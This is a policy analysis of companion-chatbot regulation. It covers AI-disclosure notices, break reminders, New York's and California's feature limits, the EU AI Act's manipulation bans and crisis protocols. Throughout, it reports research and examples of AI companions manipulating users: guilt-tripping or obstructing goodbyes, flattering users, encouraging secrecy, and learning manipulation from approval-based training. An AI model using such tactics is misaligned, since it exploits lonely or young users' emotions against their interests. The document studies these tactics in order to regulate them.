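### Break reminders and time limits

The main laws combine notices and interruptions in quite different ways.

| Law | Who learns that it is AI, and when | Break reminder or time limit |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Anyone who could reasonably be misled; known minors always | Known minors: a reminder at least every three hours |
| California, Adam's Law | Children, with repeats during long sessions | Children: one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes it |
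| New York, 2025 law | Everyone, at the start and every three hours | None |
| Washington | Everyone, at the start and every three hours; known minors every hour | None |
| China | Everyone, with extra pop-ups for users who show excessive dependence | Those users: a reminder every two hours; minors: time limits in a special mode |

California's three-hour reminder would hardly ever have appeared in the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, where even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day. A girl who talks to a companion chatbot for 40 minutes every night, when she should be asleep, would never see it.

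According to Latham & Watkins, China's reminder goes to people who show signs of excessive dependence. To find them, an operator has to watch how people use the service and perhaps read what they write. A false alarm only shows the user an unnecessary pop-up, but dependent people find it hardest to stop, so a reminder is likely to work worst on them. An earlier draft, described in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, had operators prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. That version looks better because an operator can time a session without learning anything private.

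Adam's Law goes beyond reminders by setting default limits, which nobody can change for a child unless a parent's account is linked. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that even OpenAI supported the law. If a service doesn't determine users' ages, an adult who hasn't proved her age could lose access to her assistant after working on a tax return for two hours.

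The limits have obvious gaps. The daily cap covers only the chatbots under one operator's control, so a child who reaches it can switch to a competitor's. The statute doesn't define how long a child must stay away before a new session begins. It also makes no exception for a pupil revising for an exam or a child who reaches the limit while in distress. An operator should at least connect a distressed child to help before closing the conversation.

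California also seems to have left a six-month gap. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three-hour reminder and its other duties towards known minors. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets no later date for the deletion, but the replacement duties don't start until 1 July. Until then, operators would apparently have no duty under either statute to remind a child to take a break, though they could leave the existing reminders on.

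ITIF opposes mandatory reminders and mandatory limits. It argues that children will open extra accounts or borrow their parents', that limits on access to speech will face constitutional challenges, and that parents should decide. China's experience with video games supports the point about evasion. In 2019 China limited minors to 90 minutes of play on most days. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common. The data didn't identify minors, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among children.

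### Experiments on labels and reminders

No published trial seems to have tested the reminders in these laws on people with long-standing AI companions. Related experiments suggest that people can believe a label without being protected by it.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They labeled it as written by an AI for some participants, labeled it as written by a human expert for others, and left it unlabeled for the rest. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The argument shifted opinion by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect. Legislatures should not rely on a notice to protect people from persuasion.

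Labeling a reply as AI seems to make it less comforting. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. Labels may therefore weaken a companion's hold on someone, but they may also take away its benefit, because feeling heard appears to explain most of the short-term relief from loneliness that companions provide. The effect could be smaller for companion users, who knowingly chose an AI.

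Reminders might harm isolated people. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that someone whose only source of support is a chatbot may feel more alone when told again that it isn't human. They infer this from earlier research rather than from a trial of reminders. Another risk is that reminders lead people to confide more. Frei and Sparzynski mention studies in which knowing that a chatbot is artificial increased trust and self-disclosure, particularly among socially anxious people. That is plausible, since software won't gossip or look shocked. These risks don't justify abolishing notices, but they are a good reason to test them on isolated people before requiring one every hour.

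The best evidence on interrupting long use comes from gambling. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared two pop-ups that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games. A plain message led 0.67% of players to stop. A message that also told them how few people play that long and corrected common mistakes about winning led 1.39% to stop, about twice as many, but more than 98% still kept playing. Chatting differs from gambling, but there is little reason to expect a bland pop-up to work much better when someone is talking to a companion they love.

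### Whether users already know

Data & Society, an American research institute, spent over a year talking to chatbot users, therapists, clinicians and developers. Oduro reports that its participants generally knew they weren't talking to a person but found comfort in the chatbot anyway. This agrees with a much older observation that people attribute feelings to programs they know to be programs, known as the ELIZA effect after a simple chatbot from 1966. The usual case for disclosure, however, assumes that people are confused about what they are talking to.

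Oduro and ITIF therefore both have doubts about notices, but they want opposite things from lawmakers. Oduro wants limits, for users of every age, on designs that foster dependence. Oduro also wants notices to appear during emotionally heavy exchanges and explain the system's limitations, its mental health risks and the signs of dependence. ITIF would leave most design choices to companies and parents, and teach children how such products work.

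The weakness of labels supports Oduro's conclusion better than ITIF's. If telling people the truth doesn't protect them, any protection they need has to come from something else, and parental controls don't help a grieving adult. ITIF does want mandatory disclosure when a chatbot's answer contains paid content. That is a good idea because users can't see that a seller paid for a recommendation. A notice that a companion is software is less useful because they usually know that already.

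Some people don't know they are talking to an AI, and research on willing adult participants will mostly miss them. ITIF concedes that children are worse than adults at telling the real from the imaginary. A young child won't understand "artificially generated output" and may need to hear "I'm a computer, not a person" many times.

A woman with dementia may read a notice at breakfast that she is talking to an AI, understand it, and forget it by lunch. She needs the notice repeated and a truthful answer whenever she asks who is speaking. The answer should be brief and calm, because repeated correction can be distressing.

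The reply to Oduro and ITIF is strong for young children and people with cognitive impairment, but much weaker for people with delusions. A man who believes that an AI has chosen him to carry a message already knows that it is an AI, so the standard notice doesn't contradict him. He may even take the notice as proof that the company is trying to silence the chatbot. He needs a chatbot that doesn't endorse his belief, and rules against chatbots claiming to be conscious would help him more than another label.

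### Rewriting a notice and testing it

Here is a notice that would satisfy many compliance departments:

> You are talking to an AI, and its messages are not written by a human. You have been using this service for a long time and may want to take a break.

A lonely man who has been talking to his companion since before midnight learns nothing from it. This would be better:

> This is a message from the app. It's 1.40 a.m. and you've been chatting for two hours. Your companion is a computer program, so nobody is waiting up for you and you won't hurt anyone by stopping. Your chat will still be here tomorrow.

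The operator would put two buttons of equal size below the message, one to stop for the night and one to continue. The new version shows him the time, which he may have lost track of, and addresses the guilt that might keep him there, without belittling the relationship. It comes from the app because the same words from the companion might feel like a rejection. North Carolina's proposed SB 624 would go further by requiring companions to disclose that they are statistical models without emotions or preferences. That disclosure fits better at sign-up, when people have the patience for it.

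To test the new notice, the operator should randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare how many leave within ten minutes of seeing it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in the gambling study, the operator would need about 3,100 long sessions with each version.

It should also check whether people come back five minutes later, how much they use the chatbot between midnight and 5 a.m. over the following month, and whether they have moved to another product. A few days after the notice, it could ask a sample of users whether they think a person reads their messages and whether they think the companion is hurt when they leave. Adam's Law will require operators to test their safety features with children and parents by January 2028, but only to see whether people can find and use them.

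The operator should also compare how many of the users who were isolated at the start get much worse with each version. If the new notice shortens sessions but leaves more of those users in distress, it has failed.

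## Restrict features that build attachment or exploit weakness

A companion chatbot's messages urging a user to stay can cancel out even the best break reminder. Several governments have therefore started to restrict what these products may do, mostly when the user is a child. The rules range from changing a setting that a parent can change back to keeping children off a product altogether.

| Restriction | Example | What a 16-year-old can still use | Who can lift it |
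|---|---|---|---|
| Protective default | Adam's Law in California | A companion that starts with its memory and notifications off | A parent with a linked account |
| Ban on listed features | S9051B in New York | A chatbot without the twelve unsafe features | Nobody, until the user turns 18 |
| Ban on products capable of foreseeable harm | Connecticut's 2026 law | Only products that pass the test | Nobody, until the user turns 18 |
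| Exclusion | China's ban on virtual partners and relatives; Character.AI's closure of open-ended chat to minors | Other services, or other parts of the same app | Nobody, until the user turns 18 |

### Defaults and parental controls

Eichen and Leong explain that Adam's Law requires operators to switch off persistent memory and push notifications for children by default. A companion without notifications can't message a 13-year-old at bedtime to say it misses her, and one without memory has less information about her to use when she returns.

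For a child whose parents never link an account, this default works as a ban. Some of these children have inattentive parents and may have the best reasons to want a chatbot that remembers them. But they have nobody at home who would notice if an attachment to it became harmful, so the safer setting is probably right for them too.

China gives parents more control. According to Latham & Watkins, once an operator identifies a user as a minor, that user may use only a special mode. Parents can receive safety alerts, see summaries of use, block particular characters and limit spending. Children under 14 also need a parent's consent to use any human-like service. Blocking characters is useful because parents can remove one that upsets their child without restricting the rest of the app.

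Parents learn little from a weekly total of the hours and money their child spends on an agent, but a hostile father could learn from a summary of topics that his daughter is gay. If she expects that, she may borrow a friend's phone or stop asking questions. For older teenagers, operators could show parents the time and money spent and keep the topics private.

### Banning features, products or users

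Almost nobody defends four of the twelve features New York lists as unsafe. The New York State Senate's text bans sexually explicit output and output that promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse. It also bans putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails and encouraging a child to keep secrets, withdraw from people or avoid help. Seven other features concern how a chatbot talks and what it remembers, and these cause most of the controversy. The twelfth item lets the attorney general add any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors.

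Operators can learn from a list roughly what to remove, but the list omits whatever its drafters didn't think of. For example, the twelve features don't include unpredictable rewards for coming back each day, a familiar way to keep children playing games.

Connecticut avoids this gap by judging the whole product. Its law bars operators from offering minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of causing them certain kinds of harm. California's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, which would have kept chatbots from under-18s unless companies could ensure that the chatbots couldn't have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it. Newsday reported that he feared such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products.

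His worry depends on what "capable" means. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in one of every 100,000 conversations, and minors have two million conversations with it a day. It would encourage self-harm in 20 of those conversations, so it is plainly capable of doing so. A court that required a rate of zero, which no operator could promise, would in effect exclude minors. If the court instead required the operator to make the harm reasonably unlikely, the test would be demanding but possible to pass. A legislature that chooses this approach should specify which standard it intends.

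China's ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors applies even if a parent consents. The ban on partners is easy to defend because virtual partners may shape what a child expects of real ones. The ban on relatives is harder to judge. It stops a 12-year-old from talking to a simulation of his dead mother, and there seems to be no good evidence on whether that would comfort him or make it harder for him to accept her death.

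Character.AI went further voluntarily, announcing in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then it capped their chats at two hours a day and gradually lowered the cap. It offered them tools for making stories and videos instead. Press reports described teenagers saying tearful goodbyes to their characters, which shows that some young users were strongly attached, but nobody seems to have published figures on how they fared afterwards or which products they moved to.

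### A 16-year-old after a family quarrel

An example makes New York's limits on ordinary conversation easier to judge. Suppose a 16-year-old closes a chatbot at six, quarrels with her mother about her grades and opens the chatbot again at nine. She writes that her mother never listens, that she herself shouted first and that she isn't going down for dinner. The table applies the text of S9051B to possible replies, though a court might interpret some of the limits differently.

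| Limit | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Human emotions | "I'm so angry for you." | "That sounds like a horrible evening." |
| Personal relationship | "You'll always have me." | "You can think it through here if that helps." |
| Personal opinions | "I think your mum is being unfair." | "She may be worried about your grades and showing it badly." |
| Flattery or sycophancy | "You're far more mature than she is." | "Shouting first may have made it harder for her to listen." |
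| Unprompted emotional questions | "Are you feeling lonely tonight?", before she has written anything | "What did she say that hurt most?" |
| Personal memory | "She took your phone last month as well." | "Has this happened before?" |
| Secrecy and isolation | "Stay up here. She doesn't need to know we talked." | "Is there another adult you trust?" |

The permitted replies are kind enough, and most of them are better than the forbidden ones. The ban on flattery is especially useful. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, in one of which participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. A flattering chatbot left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The participants were adults, but there is little reason to expect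 a furious 16-year-old to resist flattery better.

The limit on opinions may achieve less than it appears to. It covers output "framed as" the chatbot's personal opinions, so the chatbot might comply just by dropping "I think" from the sentence about the unfair mother. The sentence could still count as sycophancy, but only if the chatbot was agreeing with the girl regardless of the facts, and it has only her account of the quarrel.

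The limit on emotional questions depends on who raises the subject. The chatbot can ask what hurt most because the girl has just described a quarrel. If she had instead asked for chemistry help in an unusually flat tone, a question about her mood might go beyond a direct response, even though a good teacher would ask it.

### Whether the memory limit hides an earlier disclosure of self-harm

New York's memory limit covers health and personal information from any earlier session, however recent, as well as anything more than twelve hours old. The girl ended her session at six, so at nine the chatbot can't use what she told it about her mother at half past five. The bill doesn't define a session, so an operator might treat an app left open in the background as one long session. The girl's protection would then depend on whether she fully closes the app.

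The limit has a sound purpose, since memory can deepen a child's attachment and reveal her weaknesses to the operator. But the New York State Senate's text has no exception for emergencies.

Suppose the girl wrote on Tuesday that she had cut her arm, and on Thursday she asks where to buy a long-sleeved swimsuit. On its own, this is a question about shopping. A chatbot that connected it with Tuesday's message would be using health information from an earlier session, which the text forbids. Read literally, then, the limit does hide an earlier disclosure of self-harm. It also makes another part of the same law harder to obey, because a chatbot that must ignore Tuesday's message is more likely to give an answer that helps the girl keep hurting herself.

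Operators have some ways around this. They can respond on Tuesday, when she makes the disclosure, and New York's 2025 law already requires a protocol for that. The memory limit covers only information "acquired from the user", so it wouldn't cover a warning from her father. And since the limit applies to features that operate during a conversation, an operator might argue that its staff can review Tuesday's messages between conversations. That argument is untested, and such a review would let strangers read what she wrote.

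It would be better for the legislature to amend the law to let operators keep a short record that a child may be in serious danger, provided they use it only to keep the child safe and delete it after a fixed period, such as 30 days. The operator would still hold a very sensitive fact about the child, but could not use it to make the chatbot more appealing. The attorney general can issue regulations under the law, but it is doubtful that they could create an exception the legislature left out.

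### What the EU forbids

The EU's AI Act protects adults as well as children. Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation by AI systems, and Article 5(1)(b) bans harmful exploitation of certain vulnerabilities. Each ban applies only when every element in its column is present.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a): manipulation | Article 5(1)(b): exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
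| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Material distortion: the technique appreciably impairs an informed decision, and the person decides something they otherwise would not have | Material distortion, with no need to show an impaired decision |
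| Harm | Significant harm that has happened or is reasonably likely | The same |
| Causation | A plausible link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm | A plausible link from the exploitation to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm |

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets each element. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the guidelines also don't cover the further prohibitions that have applied since 2 December 2026.

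**Conduct** is the easiest element to prove. It covers both the company that supplies the system and the company that uses it in a service, each within its own responsibilities.

The **methods** covered by Article 5(1)(a) include stimuli too brief or faint to notice, false information that misleads people, and techniques that exploit biases or psychological weaknesses. A technique that a person notices can still count if they can't resist it. No human has to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully" in the article. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate people because its training rewarded their approval, similar to what happened in the experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues. The ban doesn't apply if the manipulative behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken proper precautions.

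**Material distortion** means a substantial effect on what someone does. Authorities normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would respond. When a system tailors its messages to one person, authorities can instead ask how that person would respond, a test well suited to AI companions.

**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether small effects accumulate and whether the harm is reversible. They also consider whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. They disregard causes outside the company's control, such as a user's depression after events the company knew nothing about.

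The Commission wants both bans read narrowly because they carry the Act's heaviest fines. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the threshold is high and some of its elements are highly subjective.

### Random rewards and a lonely adult

Suppose an AI companion for children gives a 12-year-old a rare outfit for her character on some days and nothing on others. The system tracks when her interest fades and times the next prize to bring her back. Most 12-year-olds have limited self-control, so the system is exploiting a vulnerability due to her age. If the prizes lead her to play for two hours a night instead of one, the system has also changed her behaviour substantially.

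Harm is the difficult element to prove. The European Commission describes a very similar game and lists lost sleep, poor school results and social difficulties among its possible consequences. It also recommends a precautionary approach for children. A regulator could strengthen the case by comparing children who received random prizes with children who received the same number on a fixed schedule. If only the first group lost sleep, the link between random prizes and lost sleep would be fairly clear.

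The case would be weaker if ordinary software drew the prizes at random, because the AI system might then play no part in the exploitation. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, might fill that gap. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty new duties, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would ban selling loot boxes (virtual prizes with unknown contents) to minors and let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

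Suppose a lonely man of 45 has an AI companion. Whenever he says goodnight, it replies that it will be lying awake alone, and he stays another hour. Within a few months, he is arriving late for work.

Article 5(1)(b) fits his case badly. Being 45 is not a vulnerability due to age, and loneliness is not a disability. According to the European Commission, loneliness is not a specific socio-economic situation either, because anyone may experience it. That reasoning isn't entirely convincing, since anyone may also lose a job or fall into debt, and the Commission accepts that temporary unemployment and over-indebtedness may be covered. The Act's wording is "social or economic situation", and having nobody to talk to is arguably a social situation. A court could agree, but the Commission's preference for narrow readings counts against it. If he were also deep in debt, he would still have to show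 that the companion exploited the debt.

Article 5(1)(a) is more promising, and the Commission says that it may cover the exploitation of loneliness. Inducing guilt is a manipulative technique, and the man may be unable to resist it even though he knows that software doesn't lie awake. One extra hour would probably be too minor to count as material distortion, but an hour every night might be enough. He would also need evidence of significant harm. The Commission counts it as significant psychological harm when a companion makes users dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour. It says the ban doesn't cover a companion whose human-like design merely makes people more engaged, if it isn't reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. A few tired mornings probably wouldn't help his case, but losing his job would.

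EU policy on this kind of product is unsettled. digitalGOV, a Portuguese government site, reports that the Commission has reviewed the Act's list of prohibitions and will monitor emotional support chatbots because it needs more evidence about them.

### Saying goodbye

The man's companion uses a common tactic. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes, 200 in each of six companion apps. In five of the apps, the companions tried to keep the user from leaving in an average of 37% of their replies. They said the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something he would miss, claimed to be hurt, demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding him back. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which its maker built to support well-being, never did this.

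In experiments with 3,300 American adults, the researchers also found that such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Most people who say goodbye send little or nothing more, so even a 14-fold increase may mean only a few extra messages. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, which makes it hard to argue that the tactic gives users something they want.

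According to Latham & Watkins, China's Measures require operators to offer convenient ways to leave, such as a button, voice command or keyword. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. The rule protects adults as well as children, and nobody has to prove that the user was vulnerable or suffered harm. New York's S9051B, by contrast, lets the operator keep making the 45-year-old feel guilty once it has checked his age.

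Banning obstructive goodbyes seems clearly right. It takes away nothing users value, and the result for Flourish shows that an app can do without such replies. A regulator can also test for them easily. If a tactic appears in 5% of replies, 200 test goodbyes will almost certainly reveal it, although they would have about a 13% chance of missing a tactic that appears in 1% of replies.

An ordinary "see you tomorrow" should end the conversation, but the rule needs one exception, because "goodbye" can be a suicidal person's last message. China's Measures separately require operators to intervene when someone's life is in danger, and that duty should come first.

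### Less flattery without colder answers

New York's ban on sycophancy is worth having only if developers can comply without making chatbots useless or unpleasant. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues reduced sycophancy by training models on invented examples in which a claim was true or false regardless of what the user believed. The models became less likely to repeat a user's mistaken opinion, and their scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

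In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer versions made more mistakes, with error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on some tasks. They were also more likely to endorse false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness. This is worrying because people in distress may want warmth the most, and they need accuracy just as much. But the researchers trained the models for warmth without also rewarding accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that warmth necessarily makes models less accurate.

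OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 in August 2025 suggests that a model can be made friendlier without becoming more sycophantic, at least within the range that OpenAI tried. The company reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on tests designed to provoke them. Many users complained that the new model felt cold, so OpenAI made it warmer, and its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

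Commercial pressure may be a bigger obstacle than technology. In experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again. An operator that removes flattery may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is a good reason to apply the same rule to all operators.

### Vague terms, lost tutoring and lost support

S9051B defines neither "flattery" nor "sycophancy". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." The Business Council gave the example of a tutor that says, "I think you did a great job on that answer," which is praise and an opinion, but also true if the answer was good.

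The attorney general could solve much of this problem by defining sycophancy in a way that inspectors can test. A reply could count as sycophantic if it changes a factual claim or a judgement of quality to suit what the user believes or hopes. An inspector would submit the same essay to an AI tutor twice, once with a note that the pupil is proud of it and once with a note that she thinks it is poor. If the tutor gives the first submission a higher grade, it is sycophantic. Under this definition, a tutor could still praise a good essay. Without such a definition, cautious operators will probably remove all encouragement, since each violation can cost up to $25,000.

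The Business Council also argued that the bill would hurt pupils from poorer families most, because they use AI in place of private tutors. It was criticizing an earlier version, which it said banned first-person pronouns and let individuals sue. The law Governor Hochul signed does neither, but the argument about tutoring still applies. A wealthy family can hire a human tutor who remembers everything a pupil finds difficult, while the law's memory limit restricts what an AI tutor can use. A pupil's trouble with quadratic equations may not count as "personal" information, but a cautious operator might erase it anyway. Regulations could state that a record of schoolwork is not personal information for this purpose.

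The industry and child-safety campaigners fought over the bill until Hochul signed it. In its *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked her to reject it. According to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, more than 20 organisations and over 300 mental health practitioners in New York endorsed it. The practitioners' support suggests that many clinicians don't regard simulated friendship as help that teenagers need, but it isn't evidence of what will happen when the friendship stops.

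A restriction can hurt people who are already attached. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) reports that users felt a sense of loss when OpenAI made one of its models less emotional and intimate. After a backlash, the company restored the features while strengthening its safety measures. Companion chatbots also give some users short-term relief from loneliness, which a restriction could take away. The paper recommends introducing restrictions gradually and with adequate notice. Character.AI's falling time limit was at least an attempt at this, although four weeks is a short time to end a relationship that may have lasted a year.

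Some users will move to products that ignore the rules, though nobody has good figures on how many. Suppose a companion seriously harms 2% of its users, a restriction halves that to 1%, and an unregulated alternative harms 6%. The restriction then reduces total harm as long as fewer than one in five users move to the alternative. That limit is lower if the most dependent users are the most likely to leave. Mild restrictions therefore have an advantage, because they give people less reason to leave.

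Regulators can also make the unregulated products harder to obtain. According to Fraser and colleagues, an Australian industry code covers the websites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. These sites must take complaints, report to the regulator and require their customers to follow Australian law. This would not stop a determined 17-year-old from running a downloaded model on his own computer, but that is a much smaller problem than an app with a million users.

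### Relational accountability

Fraser and colleagues think most chatbot regulation tries to solve the wrong problem. It usually relies on what they call "locks and blocks". Locks keep out certain users, typically children, and blocks stop certain output, such as encouragement of suicide. Fraser and colleagues consider both necessary but, like Xu and colleagues, they think much of the harm comes from how a user's relationship with a chatbot develops.

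Fraser and colleagues want regulators to combine these tools with two other kinds of measures. **Relational measures** respond to how a user's relationship with the AI is developing, for example by moving a distressed user to a less emotive model or towards other people. **Accountability measures** make the company answerable to someone outside it, through risk assessments, complaints procedures, annual reports and dedicated safety staff. The researchers find that OpenAI has the most advanced relational measures, but nobody outside the company can enforce them. They consider Australia's code the most balanced of the systems they compare, though it has strong accountability measures and few relational ones. One of the researchers discloses an honorary advisory role with the regulator that administers the code.

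Fraser and colleagues' comparison covers the laws that New York and California passed in 2025. New York has since moved closer to their position with S9051B, which makes simulated friendship itself unlawful for children. But the bill uses a list, and they doubt that any list can address the underlying problem of the power companies gain when people rely on them emotionally.

They propose a general duty of care as a remedy. A company would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in its users' best interests, and meeting a list of specific requirements would not be enough. They compare this to other areas of law in which someone who benefits from another person's reliance owes that person a greater duty.

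The duty would help the lonely 45-year-old considerably, because he wouldn't have to fit his loneliness into a legal category. If the company's own tests showed that guilt kept isolated users awake, the company would have to stop using it, even if he hadn't lost his job yet. The duty would also suit the girl who disclosed self-harm, because it would let the chatbot remember her disclosure for her safety but forbid the company to exploit it.

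The objection is that nobody would know in advance exactly what the duty required. "Best interests" is even vaguer than "sycophancy", and companies would have to decide what people's best interests are. A company might conclude that a widow would be better off without the AI companion she enjoys. Companies would also press for precise rules that protect them from lawsuits. Fraser and colleagues say that this happened in the UK, where plans for a broad duty of care for online platforms became a set of fairly specific requirements.

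A legislature could limit the uncertainty of a duty of care by using it only where a list of banned features doesn't work well. Obstructing a goodbye, encouraging a child to keep secrets and claiming to suffer when the user leaves are specific acts with almost no value to anyone, so the legislature can ban them. Memory, warmth and praise help some people and harm others. A duty of care suits these features better because it takes into account how the company uses them and what it knows about the results. To enforce the duty, a regulator would need the company's internal experiments, particularly those showing which users stayed longest and how they were doing a few months later.

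## Respond to crisis and growing dependence

Some people are already suicidal when they open a chatbot, and they need the agent to detect the risk and respond well. A ban on flattery or guilt-tripping won't protect them from that immediate danger. All twelve American companion chatbot laws require operators to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help, according to Tobey and colleagues. Washington's protocol must also identify eating disorders, MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* reports.

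China also requires operators to respond to emergencies. The EU's AI Act imposes no specific duty to maintain a crisis protocol. In the UK, general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside the Online Safety Act's narrow definitions, as Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) note in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*.

### The steps of a crisis protocol

A full protocol starts when software detects a possible emergency. The operator assesses how serious it is, and the agent answers the user and refers them to a service that can help. If the danger continues, the operator escalates its response and may involve another person. The operator then reviews what happened. The table compares the text of SB 243, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), Adam's Law and China's Measures. The column on China's Measures relies on the full Japanese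 translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

| Step | California, SB 243 | Oregon | California, Adam's Law (children) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts | Evidence-based methods for detecting suicidal or self-harm thoughts or intent | No stated method | Promptly identify risks to users' safety |
| Assess | Nothing stated | Whether the user keeps expressing such thoughts after a referral | Whether a threat is credible and imminent | Whether the user shows extreme emotion, or faces danger to life or a major financial loss |
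| Answer | No suicide or self-harm content | No encouragement of suicide or self-harm | No promotion of suicide or self-harm | Calm the user and encourage them to seek help |
| Refer | A crisis line or text service | The 988 crisis line, or a youth line for under-25s | A clear and timely referral to a crisis service | Assistance, with no particular service named |
| Escalate | Nothing stated | "Additional intervention" based on clinical best practice | A direct connection to a crisis line, or notice to a parent | Intervene with "necessary measures" |
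| Involve another person | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | A linked parent, if the operator chooses that option | The user's guardian or emergency contact |
| Review | Publish the protocol | Publish the protocol | Keep certain records for at least three years | Assess how well the service handles emergencies |

SB 243 mostly forbids harmful content and requires a referral. If a man writes that he wants to die, sees the number for a crisis line and replies that he isn't calling anyone, the operator has already done nearly everything the statute describes. Oregon requires more, because the operator's protocol must cover someone who continues to express suicidal thoughts after the referral. Colorado and Georgia also require escalation, according to Tobey and colleagues.

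Oregon leaves the content of the additional intervention to clinical expertise, so protocols can change as clinicians learn more, but inspectors have little to measure a protocol against. Operators should at least write down what the agent does after someone refuses help a first and a second time, and which clinicians approved it.

### How well models notice distress

The statutes mostly assume that people say they are suicidal, but many don't, or they reveal it gradually. Peart and colleagues worked with three experienced mental health support workers to test how six AI models respond to less obvious signs of depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each of nine scenarios, a user asked for everyday help, such as replying to a friend or cooking with what was in the kitchen, and mentioned five worrying details. No single detail amounted to a crisis, but together they were a reason for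 concern.

The support workers decided what a good reply would be in each scenario. In milder cases the model should finish the task and gently suggest support, and in serious ones it should put the task aside. Each model received the five details either all in the 21st message or scattered through the conversation.

The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations. When the details appeared together, four of the models (DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Llama 4 Maverick) replied as the support workers wanted in 26–59% of cases. When the details were scattered, they did so in only 3–6%. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, scored 68–97% and 59–87%. The Claude results show that a model can connect scattered signs, so the other four models' failure to do so isn't an inherent limit of the technology.

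Developers have reported much higher scores for their own models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's compliance with the company's rules on delusions, psychosis and mania had risen from 27% to 93%, and Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm. These figures don't contradict the new ones, because the tests covered different models and situations. But a regulator who sees only a developer's score should ask whether the test users stated their distress plainly. In an earlier test by Liu and colleagues, reviewed by Peart and colleagues, three assistants intervened appropriately 87.5% of the time when they received a user's messages in one prompt, and 50% of the time when they received the same messages over five turns.

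The new test also has limits. Its users follow a script and don't react to what the model says. It scores the reply to the 21st message, when a model that had raised a concern earlier might reasonably say less. *DistressBench* (2026), another test of crisis support, suggests how much such a choice matters. Counting what a model did at any turn, instead of only the last, marked a further 13.5% of its criteria as met. Models scored lower on its multi-turn tasks (0.685) than on its single-turn tasks (0.742), but the longer tasks may simply be harder. An attempt to measure decline turn by turn failed because clinicians hardly agreed on the individual turns. Their agreement was about 0.03, compared with 0.64 for final replies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

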